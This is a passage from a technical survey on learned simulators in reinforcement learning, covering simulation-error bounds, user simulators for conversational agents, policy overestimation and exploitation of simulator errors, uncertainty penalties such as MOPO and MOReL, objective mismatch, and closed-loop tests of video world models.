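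On the Ant benchmark, which uses a four-legged walking robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match what its model-free counterpart achieved with 3 million. On the Hopper benchmark, which uses a one-legged robot, single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, although the simulator was still fairly accurate at that length. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.

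MBPO did less well in later tests. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) ran it with single-step rollouts on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a benchmark with similar robots and the same physics engine. On six tasks, the policy never improved on its random starting point, while the same learning method without simulated data improved immediately.

The simulator was inaccurate even on recorded data, so distribution shift alone doesn't explain MBPO's failure. The simulator's predictions were off by more than 25% of the size of the true values in all six tasks, and by more than 100% in the Hopper ones. On the benchmark where MBPO succeeds, the error settled well below 25%. Starting from recorded states doesn't help if the first simulated step is already wrong. Model error may not be the only cause, since Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried several modern fixes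 and none closed the gap consistently.

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) ends each rollout when the simulator's uncertainty gets too high, instead of fixing the rollout length k in advance. The paper proves a similar improvement guarantee, but only for the return within these short rollouts, not for the whole task.

### Simulators of people in conversation

When an agent talks to people, the simulator must predict what a person will say next. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2026) studies two ways to train such agents. In the first, the agent replies to histories from recorded conversations. It never sees how a conversation continues after its own mistakes, so the histories it meets after deployment differ from those in training. In the second, a language model plays the user. The agent trains on histories it helped to produce, but the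 simulated user may not behave like a real one.

Their theorem on the second method is an averaged simulation lemma for a conversation of H turns. After conversion to total variation and rewards between 0 and 1, it reads

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ Σ_i (H − i) ε_i,

where J and Ĵ are the agent's expected returns with the real and the simulated user, and i runs from 0 to H − 1. The error ε_i is the average distance between the real and simulated users' replies at turn i. The average covers the histories that this same agent would produce with real users.

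Wang and colleagues emphasize that the bound grows quadratically with the number of turns. For a constant error ε and the seven turns in their experiments, it is 28ε. But those experiments give only one reward, at the end of the conversation, so the earlier side-by-side comparison of real and simulated histories gives a bound that grows linearly and is 7ε for seven turns.

In the experiments, the agent was Gemma-3-4B, a small language model that helped a user edit a document or solve a mathematics problem. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, simulated the user in two versions. One was only prompted to act as a user. Wang and colleagues calibrated the other by training it to imitate user messages from thousands of conversations.

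| How the agent trained | Editing score (BLEU) | Correct answers in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3% ± 0.6 |
| On recorded conversations | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0% ± 0.0 |
| With the uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3% ± 3.4 |
| With the calibrated simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5% ± 1.3 |

BLEU measures how closely the final document matches a reference text. The figures are means and standard deviations over three runs. The clearest result is that training with the uncalibrated simulator left the agent 6 points worse at editing than no training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the simulator accepting bad edits and revealing the correct text too early. The other advantages of calibration are less certain. In mathematics, the calibrated version leads the uncalibrated one by 2.2 points, which is less than the spread between runs, and in editing it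 beats training on recorded conversations by only 0.8 points.

The calibration data also has a coverage problem. It came from conversations with the agent before training, and Wang and colleagues then froze the simulator while the agent changed. This is the single-batch method that Ross and Bagnell warn about. The theorem depends on the simulator's error on the trained agent's histories, which can be large even if the simulator fits the untrained agent's conversations well.

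A much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, produced the user messages for calibration and played the user in the final tests. No people took part in these conversations. The experiment therefore shows that imitating a particular user helps an agent serve that user. Whether this holds for people depends on how closely Qwen3-235B resembles them.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured this for customer-service conversations. They asked 451 people to carry out 165 tasks with an AI agent, then scored how closely 31 simulated users matched them. The index runs from 0 to 100 and combines behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator scored 76.0, Qwen3-235B 71.1 and Qwen2.5-7B 69.5. On reactions to the agent's errors, Qwen3-235B scored 56.3,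 well below Qwen2.5-7B's 74.8. The tasks and prompts differ from those of Wang and colleagues, but the results give little reason to treat Qwen3-235B as a stand-in for people.

The simulated users were generally too cooperative, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that in the retail part of the same benchmark, simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Changing the language model that played the user moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

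In a comparison with real users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A company that tests its simulator on a typical mix of customers could therefore find a small average error and still badly misjudge how its agent will serve one of these groups.

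## Optimizing a policy against a flawed simulator

Suppose the refund company checks its simulator on the policy its clerks follow and finds that simulated and real returns agree to within a point. If it then trains an agent in the simulator, it still knows little about how far to trust the agent's score. The company chose the clerks' policy for the check without looking at simulated scores, but training selects a policy because its simulated score is high. A policy can score well because it makes good decisions or because the simulator's errors inflate its score, and training reinforces the policy in either case.

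The worst-case simulation lemma holds for every policy, so it applies to the agent too. The averaged lemma and the company's own check apply only to the policy for which someone measured the simulator's error.

### Why the winner's score is too high

By the earlier three-term decomposition, policy loss is at most the simulator's underestimate of the best policy plus its overestimate of the chosen one. Selection inflates the overestimate. To see this, suppose the simulator is unbiased: if the company rebuilt it many times from fresh data, the scoring error for any policy named in advance would average zero. The best policy π* depends only on the real environment, so its average underestimate is zero. The chosen policy π̂ depends on the errors, because it is whichever policy has the highest simulated score. Therefore

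E[V̂^π̂] ≥ E[V̂^π*] = V^π* ≥ E[V^π̂].

On average, the winner's score is at least as high as the real value of the best policy, so it overestimates the winner's own real value by at least the policy loss.

Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good and their scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring policy looks about 6.5 points better than it is. The gap would be 1.5 standard deviations with 10 policies and 4.9 with a million. The company loses no return by choosing that policy, because all of them are equally good, but it badly overestimates the return it will get.

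When the policies differ in quality, the selected policy also has a lower real return, on average, than the best one. In the table, the 1,000 real values are also assumed to be normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the best policy is on average 6.5 points better than the typical one.

| Standard deviation of the scoring errors | Winner's score above the typical policy | Part that is real | Part that is error | Policy loss |
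|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 14.5 | 2.9 | 11.6 | 3.6 |

As the simulator gets worse, the best-scoring policy's simulated return rises and its real return falls. A high simulated return at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that training produced a good policy.

The overestimate is smaller when policies share errors. Among equally good policies, if the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.75, it is half as large as it would be with independent errors. Rerunning the winner in the same simulator doesn't help, because the error comes from the simulator, not from random variation between runs.

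Unlike a lottery among 1,000 candidates, training also moves the policy towards higher simulated return with each update. Once the policy has encountered an error that raises this return, later updates make it use that error more often. The result is simulator exploitation, in which the policy gains simulated return from the simulator's errors without a matching gain in real return. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) reports this in locomotion tasks, using policies trained in a simulator learned from fixed records. Without safeguards, the policies at first did about as well as those from earlier methods, but in three of the four tasks their real performance deteriorated after a few hundred updates.

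### Training the simulator against its worst policy

If the trouble is that some policy will find the simulator's errors, a developer can look for that policy first. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, by Dann, Mansour and Mohri, treats simulator learning as a game between two players. One chooses a policy π to make the evaluation error as large as possible, and the other chooses the simulator P̂ to keep that error small:

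min over P̂ of max over π of |V^π − V̂^π|.

If the largest evaluation error is e, the policy loss is at most 2e, whichever policy training selects.

Computing the maximum directly would require the real value of every policy. Dann and colleagues therefore replace the opposing policy with a critic, a neural network D that receives a state, an action and a next state. Training pushes the critic's output up for real next states and down for simulated ones, while the simulator learns to produce next states that the critic rates as highly as real ones. The method works because total variation equals half the largest gap that any critic with outputs between −1 and 1 can achieve:

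TV(P, P̂) = ½ · max over D of ( E_P[D] − E_P̂[D] ).

The resulting guarantee is that the evaluation error of every policy of interest is at most γκε/(1−γ), where ε is the average total variation error on the training data plus an allowance for an imperfect critic. The coverage constant κ must be large enough that, for every state-action pair, no policy's discounted number of visits exceeds κ times the pair's share of the data.

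This bound does not improve on the averaged simulation lemma. It shows only one factor of 1/(1−γ), but κ contains another, because κ counts visits and the discounted visits in a run add up to 1/(1−γ). So κ equals the effective horizon times the largest coverage ratio of any policy, and at γ = 0.99 it is at least 100. For the earlier override screen, where one policy has a coverage ratio of 500, κ is 50,000 and the bound is 4,950, the same as before. The critic also pushes the simulator to be accurate wherever there is data, even where no policy could exploit an error, a drawback that Dann and colleagues acknowledge.

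They bring the opposing policy back when they decide which data to collect. The real-occupancy form of the identity behind the lemma writes the evaluation error as a sum over the policy's real path. If simulated values change by at most L_V per unit of distance between states, and W(s, a) is the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated next states, then

|V^π − V̂^π| ≤ γL_V · Σ_t γ^t E_real[ W(s_t, a_t) ].

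The sum is the return π would earn in the real environment if the reward were the simulator's one-step error. Finding the policy that accumulates the most error is therefore a reinforcement learning problem, and a developer can use standard algorithms for it.

Dann and colleagues prove only the upper bound, though they call this a duality. The policy that accumulates the most one-step error need not have the largest evaluation error, because errors can cancel or have no effect on reward. For example, if the refund simulator always gets the clock in the corner of the page wrong, an error-seeking agent might spend its time on pages with clocks, even though the clock doesn't affect reward.

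In practice, the developer runs the data-collecting policy in the real environment, updates the critic and the simulator on the new transitions, improves the policy's ability to find errors, and repeats. The policy's reward is half the critic's error signal and half the task's own reward. Without the task reward, the policy might use its steps in the real environment on the chaotic motion of a robot that has already fallen over, which no competent policy needs the simulator to predict.

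Dann and colleagues first measured prediction error in five control tasks. The initial data contained few examples from "sensitive" regions with abrupt dynamics, such as ground contact and joint limits.

| Task | Average error, standard training | Average error, game | Sensitive regions, standard training | Sensitive regions, game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
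| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

In the sensitive regions, the error fell by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. In Pendulum, the average error rose because the simulator became less accurate in the easy regions. However, the comparison favours the game, because the standard simulator learned only from the biased initial data, without the extra samples.

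In a second experiment, Dann and colleagues gave both methods a million steps in a physics benchmark that stood in for the real environment. They then trained a new policy entirely in each finished simulator, with no penalty or other safeguard. The policies trained in the game's simulator came close to the best possible real return in all four tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, controlling a pendulum and reaching with an arm). Those trained in the baseline's simulator failed every task except balancing.

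The baseline's data came from an agent that pursued only the task's reward. For this step, Dann and colleagues trained a separate network on the data from the game, so both finished simulators learned by maximum likelihood. The result is therefore strong evidence for collecting data where the simulator is wrong, but it doesn't show that the adversarial loss produces a better simulator from the same data.

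The method's main requirement is access to the real environment during training. A million steps is also a lot for tasks this small. Janner and colleagues' MBPO needed 300,000 to learn to control a four-legged robot. On the live refund system, the data-collecting agent would handle real customers' claims by deliberately taking actions whose consequences the simulator predicts badly. Dann and colleagues suggest that a developer with a fixed dataset could give more weight to the records with large errors, but they did not test this, and reweighting cannot add screens that are missing from the records.

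### Penalties that make the simulated value a lower bound

A developer with fixed records can instead charge the agent for relying on doubtful predictions. Suppose that for every state and action the developer knows a number u(s, a) at least as large as the true transition error there, and that the rewards are exact. The simulated-occupancy form of the identity writes the evaluation error as a sum over the states that the policy visits in the simulator. One visit contributes at most γu(s, a)/(1−γ), because all possible futures have values between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The developer subtracts that amount from the reward:

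r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − γu(s, a)/(1−γ).

Let B(π) be the expected total penalty for π over a simulated run, and let Ṽ^π = V̂^π − B(π) be its penalized value. The simulator overestimates the value of π by at most B(π), so Ṽ^π ≤ V^π. This holds for every policy, including one chosen by searching for the highest score.

The rest of the guarantee takes one line. If π̃ has the highest penalized value, then for any other policy π

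V^π̃ ≥ Ṽ^π̃ ≥ Ṽ^π = V̂^π − B(π) ≥ V^π − 2B(π).

The last step holds because the simulator also cannot underestimate π's return by more than B(π). Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proved this result in *MOPO*, with a penalty twice as large after conversion because they did not centre the values. Setting π = π* limits the policy loss to 2B(π*). This bound depends only on the simulator's possible errors along the best policy's path, and no longer on its overestimate of the chosen policy. Ross and Bagnell needed repeated data collection to remove the corresponding term from their bound. The inequality also holds when π is the policy that produced the records. Since the simulator should be most accurate on that policy's states, the new policy should do at least nearly as well as that one.

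In the 50-step refund task, the penalty for a step is u times the points still available. Suppose the simulator is completely unreliable on the override screen and exact elsewhere. Suppose also that an agent can reach that screen after ten steps, with 40 points left. A careful policy reaches it in 1 of every 100 claims, and a shortcut policy reaches it in every claim.

| | Simulated value | Expected penalty | Penalized value | Real value |
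|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful policy | 36 | 0.4 | 35.6 | 35.8 |
| Shortcut policy | 45 | 40 | 5 | 12 |

Ordinary training picks the shortcut and earns 12 points. With the penalty, training picks the careful policy.

The penalty is large when the simulator is slightly wrong everywhere. At γ = 0.99, a transition error of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.99 points per step, almost as much as the largest possible reward. The guarantee is then no better than the doubled simulation lemma, which allowed a loss of 198 points when the maximum return is 100. Penalties help when the errors are concentrated in places a good policy can avoid.

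MOReL, the method of Kidambi and colleagues, draws a sharp line instead. It labels a state and action "known" if the developer can guarantee a transition error of at most α there. Any other action leads to a halt state with the lowest possible reward forever. With exact starting states and rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the policy loss becomes

ε_plan + 2γα/(1−γ)² + E[γ^T]/(1−γ),

where ε_plan is the planner's shortfall and T is the step at which the best policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment. If that always happens at step 10, the last term is about 90 points at γ = 0.99. If it happens at step 200, the term is only 13. The coverage ratio would be infinite in both cases if the records lacked that action.

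Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no method can always avoid a loss of this kind using records alone. They describe their upper and lower limits on the loss as equal apart from logarithmic factors, but the gap is wide. For example, if γ = 0.99 and the best policy spends a thousandth of its discounted time on unrecorded actions, the upper limit with unlimited data is 10 points and the lower limit is about 0.27.

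The halt state resembles the single state without reward or exit that Kearns and Singh used for the unknown part of the environment in E³. R-MAX, a later exploration algorithm that Luo and colleagues describe, instead assigns the maximum reward to any action that the agent has tried too few times. This leads the agent to try those actions, which is useful when it can learn from the results. An agent limited to fixed records can't correct its estimates this way, so it should treat rarely tried actions as bad.

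*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that stops simulated runs in uncertain regions and counts no reward afterwards. It shows that this is equivalent to planning with a halt state whose reward is zero. Zero is the worst outcome only if rewards cannot be negative. If every step has a negative reward, a policy could gain by steering into an uncertain region to end the run.

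*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the original analyses of MOPO and MOReL assume a known reward function. The refund company uses one network to generate both screens and rewards, so each step's penalty would also have to include an upper bound on the reward error.

### Robust decision processes

Robust decision processes reach a lower bound by another route. The designer specifies a set U of possible dynamics and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

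max over π of min over P′ in U of V^π_P′.

If U contains the real environment, a policy's lowest value over the set cannot exceed its real value. Let U contain every process whose next-state probabilities differ from the simulator's by at most u(s, a) in total variation. The penalized value is a lower bound for every process in that set, by the same proof as for the real environment, so

Ṽ^π ≤ min over P′ in U of V^π_P′ ≤ V^π.

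The robust value is thus the closer estimate. The penalty is sized for an error that replaces the best conceivable future with the worst, while the robust calculation uses the values of the states that could actually follow. In the earlier "Submit" example, the agent could still earn 36 points after a confirmation, 30 after an error message and 10 after a time-out. With u = 0.05, the worst case moves a probability of 0.05 from confirmation to time-out, which lowers the value by 0.05 × 26 = 1.3 points. The penalty lowers it by 0.05 × 40 = 2 points.

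Optimizing against worst-case dynamics requires the designer to find the dynamics that minimize return as well as search over policies. A penalty changes only the reward, so it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm without modification. Both approaches assume that the errors at different states all lower the policy's return at once, which is safe but often far from true.

Robust methods look for a policy that performs well even in the worst simulator in a given set. Dann and colleagues object that this set must be known in advance, and that nobody has it when the simulator is learned from data. They instead look for a simulator that holds up even under the worst policy.

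### Disagreement between models is not a bound on error

Penalties have the same weakness, because the proof requires u(s, a) to be at least the true error. For a small task, a developer can calculate such a bound from counts of recorded outcomes. If an action in a given state has 10 possible next states and 1,000 recorded outcomes, a standard statistical inequality limits the total variation error to 0.07 with 95% confidence. But at γ = 0.99, that makes the penalty 7 points for a step that can earn at most 1. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 points would take about 5 million recorded outcomes of that action in that state.

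For neural networks, developers rely on heuristics. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks on the same records with different random starting weights and label an action unknown when any two predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of disagreement as the usual penalty in methods modelled on MOPO. The original MOPO instead used the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state. That number is also high where the environment is random, so MOPO can penalize an action even when the simulator predicts the distribution of its outcomes perfectly.

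*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that heuristics replace the upper bound that MOPO's theory requires. This substitution matters because networks trained on the same records can all make the same mistake. If the records contain none of the permanent lockouts from the earlier example, every network predicts that lockouts don't happen. The networks' disagreement and the penalty are then both zero, and the agent's simulated score is still about twice its real value.

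A policy trained on penalized reward scores highest where the simulator is too optimistic and the uncertainty penalty is too small. Training therefore exploits errors in the uncertainty estimate just as it would exploit errors in the simulator, so an estimate that is accurate on average can still be inaccurate for the chosen policy.

Yu and colleagues concede that their estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees" and defend it with their empirical results. They tune the size of the penalty, making it larger if the estimate is too low and smaller if it is too high. Adding the penalty to MBPO raised the score on 11 of 12 standard locomotion datasets and the average from 23.5 to 36.7, on a scale where 100 is an expert's return.

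The exception was a set of records of a one-legged robot that came partly from an expert. On these, MOPO scored 23.7, against 56.0 without the penalty and 111.9 for a policy that imitated the records. If the error estimate had been valid and reasonably tight, and the policy search had succeeded, the guarantee should have ruled out a result far below the policy that produced the data, so at least one of those conditions must have failed.

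Kidambi and colleagues have more direct evidence. They tracked the penalized and the real return throughout training in four locomotion tasks, and the penalized return never rose substantially above the real one. This is consistent with the penalized return being a lower bound, although four tasks with a tuned threshold can't establish that the bound holds in other tasks. MOReL averaged 64.4 on the same 12 sets of records.

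MOReL could not make up for poor data. When the data came from a random policy instead of a partly trained one, its return fell from 3,642 to 2,354 in the one-legged task and from 3,663 to 1,001 in the four-legged task.

### Doing without penalties

Even a valid penalty for uncertainty can make an agent too cautious. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. The first pays out half the time. The records contain only plays of the first machine, so nothing is known about the second. If the penalty is large enough, the agent plays the first machine forever, even if the second always pays.

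Ni and colleagues instead maximize the average return over an ensemble of plausible environments and let the policy base its actions on what has happened so far. After deployment, the agent tries the second machine briefly and then settles on whichever seems better. In their tests with 100 plays, it earned slightly less than the cautious agent when the second machine was worse and clearly more when it was better. If every payout rate for the second machine is equally likely, an agent that always played the better machine would win 62.5 times in 100 on average, compared with 50 for one that always played the first.

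A valid penalty protects the agent in every environment that the error estimate allows, whereas this approach optimizes an average that can be high even if the policy does badly in some of them. It also depends on a realistic range of environments. If the whole ensemble overestimates the second machine, the agent will find out by playing it, but averaging can't account for the possibility of a lockout when every member leaves it out.

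The full method still uses uncertainty estimates, because disagreement between networks determines when it stops a simulated run. It then adds an estimate of the remaining value, whereas a halt state would add nothing. Ni and colleagues describe its overall results on standard benchmarks as on par with those of the leading cautious methods, which suggests that penalties are not always necessary. The slot machines also make experimenting look safer than it can be in practice, because a bad play wastes only one turn. An agent that tests an unfamiliar button on the live refund system may send money to the wrong person, and it cannot undo that by choosing better on the next claim.

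## Why a more accurate simulator can give a worse policy

Penalties and robust planning take the simulator as given, but the refund company can often also choose between simulators or keep training the one it has. A simulator with lower prediction loss on held-out records, the obvious measure for making these choices, can still produce a worse policy. This can happen because simulators are trained to predict accurately but used to choose good policies, a difference called objective mismatch.

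### Accuracy is sufficient but not necessary

The simulation lemma shows that policy loss is small if the simulator's errors are small everywhere. But small errors everywhere aren't necessary for a small loss. In the earlier choice between policies A and B, the simulator with larger errors led to the better policy. This can happen even when that simulator is far less accurate than the other.

Suppose the company has two flawed simulators. The first predicts everything correctly except the clock in the corner of the page. The transcript determines the real clock reading, but the simulator gives 60 different readings equal probability. The clock affects neither the rewards nor the rest of the page. The transition error is 59/60 at every step, so the lemma's bound is about 1,200 points in a task worth at most 50. Yet every policy that ignores the clock has the same value in this simulator as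 in reality, and the best policy can ignore the clock, so training in this simulator loses no real return.

The second simulator is exact except for one action. After 20 steps, the agent can refund the customer immediately or ask for a receipt. Asking for a receipt leads to 28 more points. An immediate refund leads to 30 more points with probability 0.90, and otherwise locks the account, so the agent earns no more points. The simulator uses a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.90. An immediate refund is therefore worth 28.5 points in the simulator but only 27 in the real system, so the trained agent chooses the refund when it should ask for a receipt.

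| | Wrong about the clock | Wrong about one refund |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation error | 0.98 at every step | 0.05 at one step |
| Excess log loss per claim | 205 nats | at most 0.02 nats |
| Policy loss | 0 | 1 point |

The second simulator is about 10,000 times better by log loss. One point per claim is a modest loss, but recurring errors cause larger ones. In the earlier breakdown example, a transition error of 0.001 led to a loss of 17.9 points out of 100.

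*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues) describes the same two possibilities. An agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong (simulator exploitation), or it may act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors.

### The experiments that gave the problem its name

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named and measured the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They describe the usual procedure as two separate optimizations. Training fits the model to the recorded transitions by maximum likelihood, and control then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under that model. Training does not use the reward, so it does not specifically favour accuracy where the reward depends on it.

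Lambert and colleagues studied two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (cartpole) and making the two-legged HalfCheetah robot run. Their agents used PETS, which uses a learned model to search for a good sequence of actions and plans again as new observations arrive. They collected 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 HalfCheetah models and measured the average reward PETS earned with each one over 10 trials. They compared this reward with the log-likelihood of three kinds of data under each model: an expert's runs, runs by PETS, and points spread over the whole range of states and actions.

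| Data used to measure likelihood | Cartpole: transitions | Cartpole: correlation with reward | HalfCheetah: transitions | HalfCheetah: correlation with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2,400 | 0.59 | 3,000 | 0.07 |
| PETS | 3,780 | 0.34 | 90,900 | 0.46 |
| Whole range | 16,807 | −0.06 | 200,000 | 0.19 |

The highest of the six correlations is 0.59, which means that likelihood accounts for at most about a third of the variation in reward. This makes it an unreliable guide to control. Lambert and colleagues conclude that the correlation weakens as the data include more than the expert's states. That holds for cartpole, but in HalfCheetah the expert data give the lowest correlation of the three datasets. They attribute the HalfCheetah pattern to early trials in which the robot failed and could not recover.

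The correlation is weak partly because Lambert and colleagues measured likelihood on small batches of shuffled transitions, in which one outlier can dominate the result. When they used unbroken stretches of a run instead, the correlation rose slightly in cartpole and the trend in HalfCheetah became clearer.

In a second experiment, Lambert and colleagues trained cartpole models on the data that covered the whole range and tested how well each model controlled the cart after every pass through the data. For networks that predict a probability distribution, the reward peaked and then fell, while the loss on held-out data was still slowly improving after 500 passes. Choosing the model with the lowest held-out loss would therefore have meant passing over an earlier one that controlled the cart better.

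The loss on PETS's own runs began to rise before the reward dropped. Lambert and colleagues take this early warning as a sign that mismatch may be preventable in simple tasks. The early rise also suggests that the validation loss was misleading partly because it averaged over the wrong states.

In their third test, they searched directly for a model that kept its likelihood but gave a low reward. They started with a cartpole model that gave a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180, and used an evolutionary search to change only its last layer, roughly 1% of its parameters. The search minimized the reward, with a large penalty for any drop in likelihood on the validation data. The reward fell to 98, averaged over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert's run, the actions planned with the original and altered models were similar except at step 25, where the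 difference spiked.

This shows that two models with nearly the same likelihood can differ greatly in how well they support control. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a bad one, because the search was designed to find one. The penalty also covered only data from PETS's earlier runs, so the altered model may have led the cart into states where its predictions were poor and nobody had measured its likelihood.

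### A likelihood fit that always chooses wrongly

Ordinary training can produce such a model without any search when the model is too simple to fit all the data and so fits whatever makes up most of it. Lee and colleagues, whose agents choose between machine-learning programs, construct a small example in which fitting the majority of the data reverses every decision.

A policy chooses which of two programs to run, and either one produces 11 bits. The first bit is the reward, and the other ten are irrelevant to the choice, like the progress messages that fill most of a program's log. For each program, the world model uses a single parameter θ as the probability that any given bit is 1. Maximum likelihood sets θ to the average rate of ones, (q + 10m)/11, where q is the probability that the reward bit is 1 and m is the probability that each of the other bits is 1.

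| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of reward, q | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Probability of a 1 in the other bits, m | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| θ fitted to all 11 bits | 1.8/11 ≈ 0.16 | 9.3/11 ≈ 0.85 |
| θ fitted to the reward bit alone | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The world model predicts a reward of 0.16 for program 1 and 0.85 for program 2, so the resulting policy picks program 2 every time and loses 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 per choice. If the developer fits θ to the reward bit alone, the policy always picks program 1, but the model predicts the whole log much less accurately. Its log loss rises from 4.9 to 15.2 nats for program 1 and from 4.7 to 11.8 nats for program 2.

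More data would not help, because the model would learn these values of θ even from unlimited logs. With d irrelevant bits, the fitted model leads to the wrong choice whenever d(m₂ − m₁) exceeds q₁ − q₂, and here one irrelevant bit is enough. Giving the reward bit its own parameter would remove the problem. The example shows that maximum likelihood can lead to the wrong choice when the model is restricted, but it does not show how often this happens with a flexible model.

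### Choosing without predicting

Lee and colleagues propose that an agent choosing between programs should skip the prediction. They train a "world reward model", ForeCritic, on pairs of programs that have already run. Given a task and two new programs, it directly estimates the probability that each would score higher.

After training on 5,000 pairs, ForeCritic picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 held-out pairs from 26 tasks. General-purpose language models acting as judges were right 53–62% of the time. The two highest of these scores, 61.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 58.8% for GPT-5.1, come from an earlier paper that tested both models on the full collection of pairs. The held-out pairs make up two-thirds of that collection.

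Some programs in the held-out pairs had also appeared in training, paired with different programs. ForeCritic was 71.5% accurate on the 501 pairs in which both programs were new. On 91 pairs from a different source, it was 70.3% accurate, compared with 63.7% for a general-purpose model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison changes two things at once. ForeCritic skips predicting the run and, unlike the general-purpose judges, it was trained on 5,000 real results. The training clearly matters, since the same model scored 54.5% before it. Lee and colleagues did not train a world model on those results, so the experiment can't show whether predicting the run is itself harmful. They say they would have liked to compare training signals and decision interfaces at matched scale.

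They also put the judges inside three programming agents. A fast judge with 56% accuracy lowered the average score of all three, in one case from 0.600 to 0.499. With ForeCritic, two agents stayed within 0.01 of their original scores and the third rose from 0.527 to 0.607. All three also needed less than a quarter of the time. Each figure comes from one run on each of ten tasks.

A theorem in the same paper concerns what prediction can add. Let X be everything the agent has before it runs a program, including the task, a description of the data and the code. A world model computes its prediction from X, perhaps with some random draws of its own. Given X, its choice is therefore independent of how the real runs turn out. If it picks program k with probability π_k, and that program's true expected reward is Q_k, the agent's expected reward is

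Σ_k π_k Q_k ≤ max_k Q_k.

The best direct selector reaches this maximum. A longer or more detailed prediction cannot exceed it, because the prediction adds no evidence about the real runs.

A perfect world model reaches the maximum too, and Lee and colleagues prove that world models and direct selectors can express the same decision rules. The theorem compares rules with the same information, not networks of the same size. A network of limited size may choose better if it first works through the run step by step. Lee and colleagues leave it to experiments to show which approach comes closer to the maximum. The limit doesn't apply if the agent gathers new evidence, for instance by training a program on a small part of the data.

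ForeCritic's objective can also differ from the agent's. ForeCritic learns which program wins more often, but the agent's goal may be the highest expected score. In the paper's example, one program always scores 0.6, and another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second program wins 51% of the time, but its expected score is about 0.31.

### Closed-loop tests of video models

Robot developers now use video models as simulators and have often judged them by how good the videos look. A closed-loop test measures how often an agent completes a task by acting on the model's predictions, observing what actually happens and planning again.

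*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) ran such tests on image and video models. At each decision, the agent proposes several plans, the model generates the expected view for each, and a scorer picks the plan to carry out. The tasks were recognizing a partly hidden object, finding the place shown in a photograph, answering questions about a building, and moving objects with a robot arm. The tests used conventional simulators in place of real environments.

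Without a world model, the agent succeeded in 50.3% of 551 object recognition trials. Zhang and colleagues tested several models both as released and after further training on recorded actions and the views that followed.

| Video model | Success as released | Success after further training |
|---|---|---|
| SVD (1.5 billion parameters) | 57.7% | 61.0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 (2 billion) | 55.4% | 60.3% |
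| Wan2.1 (14 billion) | 58.3% | 62.6% |

After this training, SVD scored higher than the released version of Wan2.1, which is over nine times its size. Runway Gen4, a commercial model, had the highest score, 64.8%, without any extra training. With 551 trials, gaps of two or three points could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that visual quality does not guarantee success and that "controllability" matters more. Their visual-quality score averages the outputs of two programs that predict how much people will like an image, without comparing the image to what actually happened. Their controllability score measures how closely the predicted views match the real ones after the same actions, so it is a form of prediction accuracy. Their result therefore supports choosing a simulator for its accurate predictions rather than its attractive videos.

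The success rate also depends on the rest of the agent. With the robot arm, the best video model raised one agent's success rate only from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 trials. A different agent, which succeeded in 24.0% of trials by itself, reached 44.7% with the same model. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) distinguishes two causes of such differences: whether the proposed plans include a good one, and whether scoring the predicted futures selects it.

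*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 measures of video quality into one score for each of 14 models. The score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with the success of robot policies trained on the models' videos, and 0.360 with success when the models planned the robot's actions. The last two figures are weak evidence because they come from only six models on two tasks. With six models, a measured correlation of 0.36 is compatible with a true one from about −0.6 to 0.9. In one of the planning tasks, five of the six models had success rates between 19% and 21%, so there was almost no difference among those five for video quality to explain.

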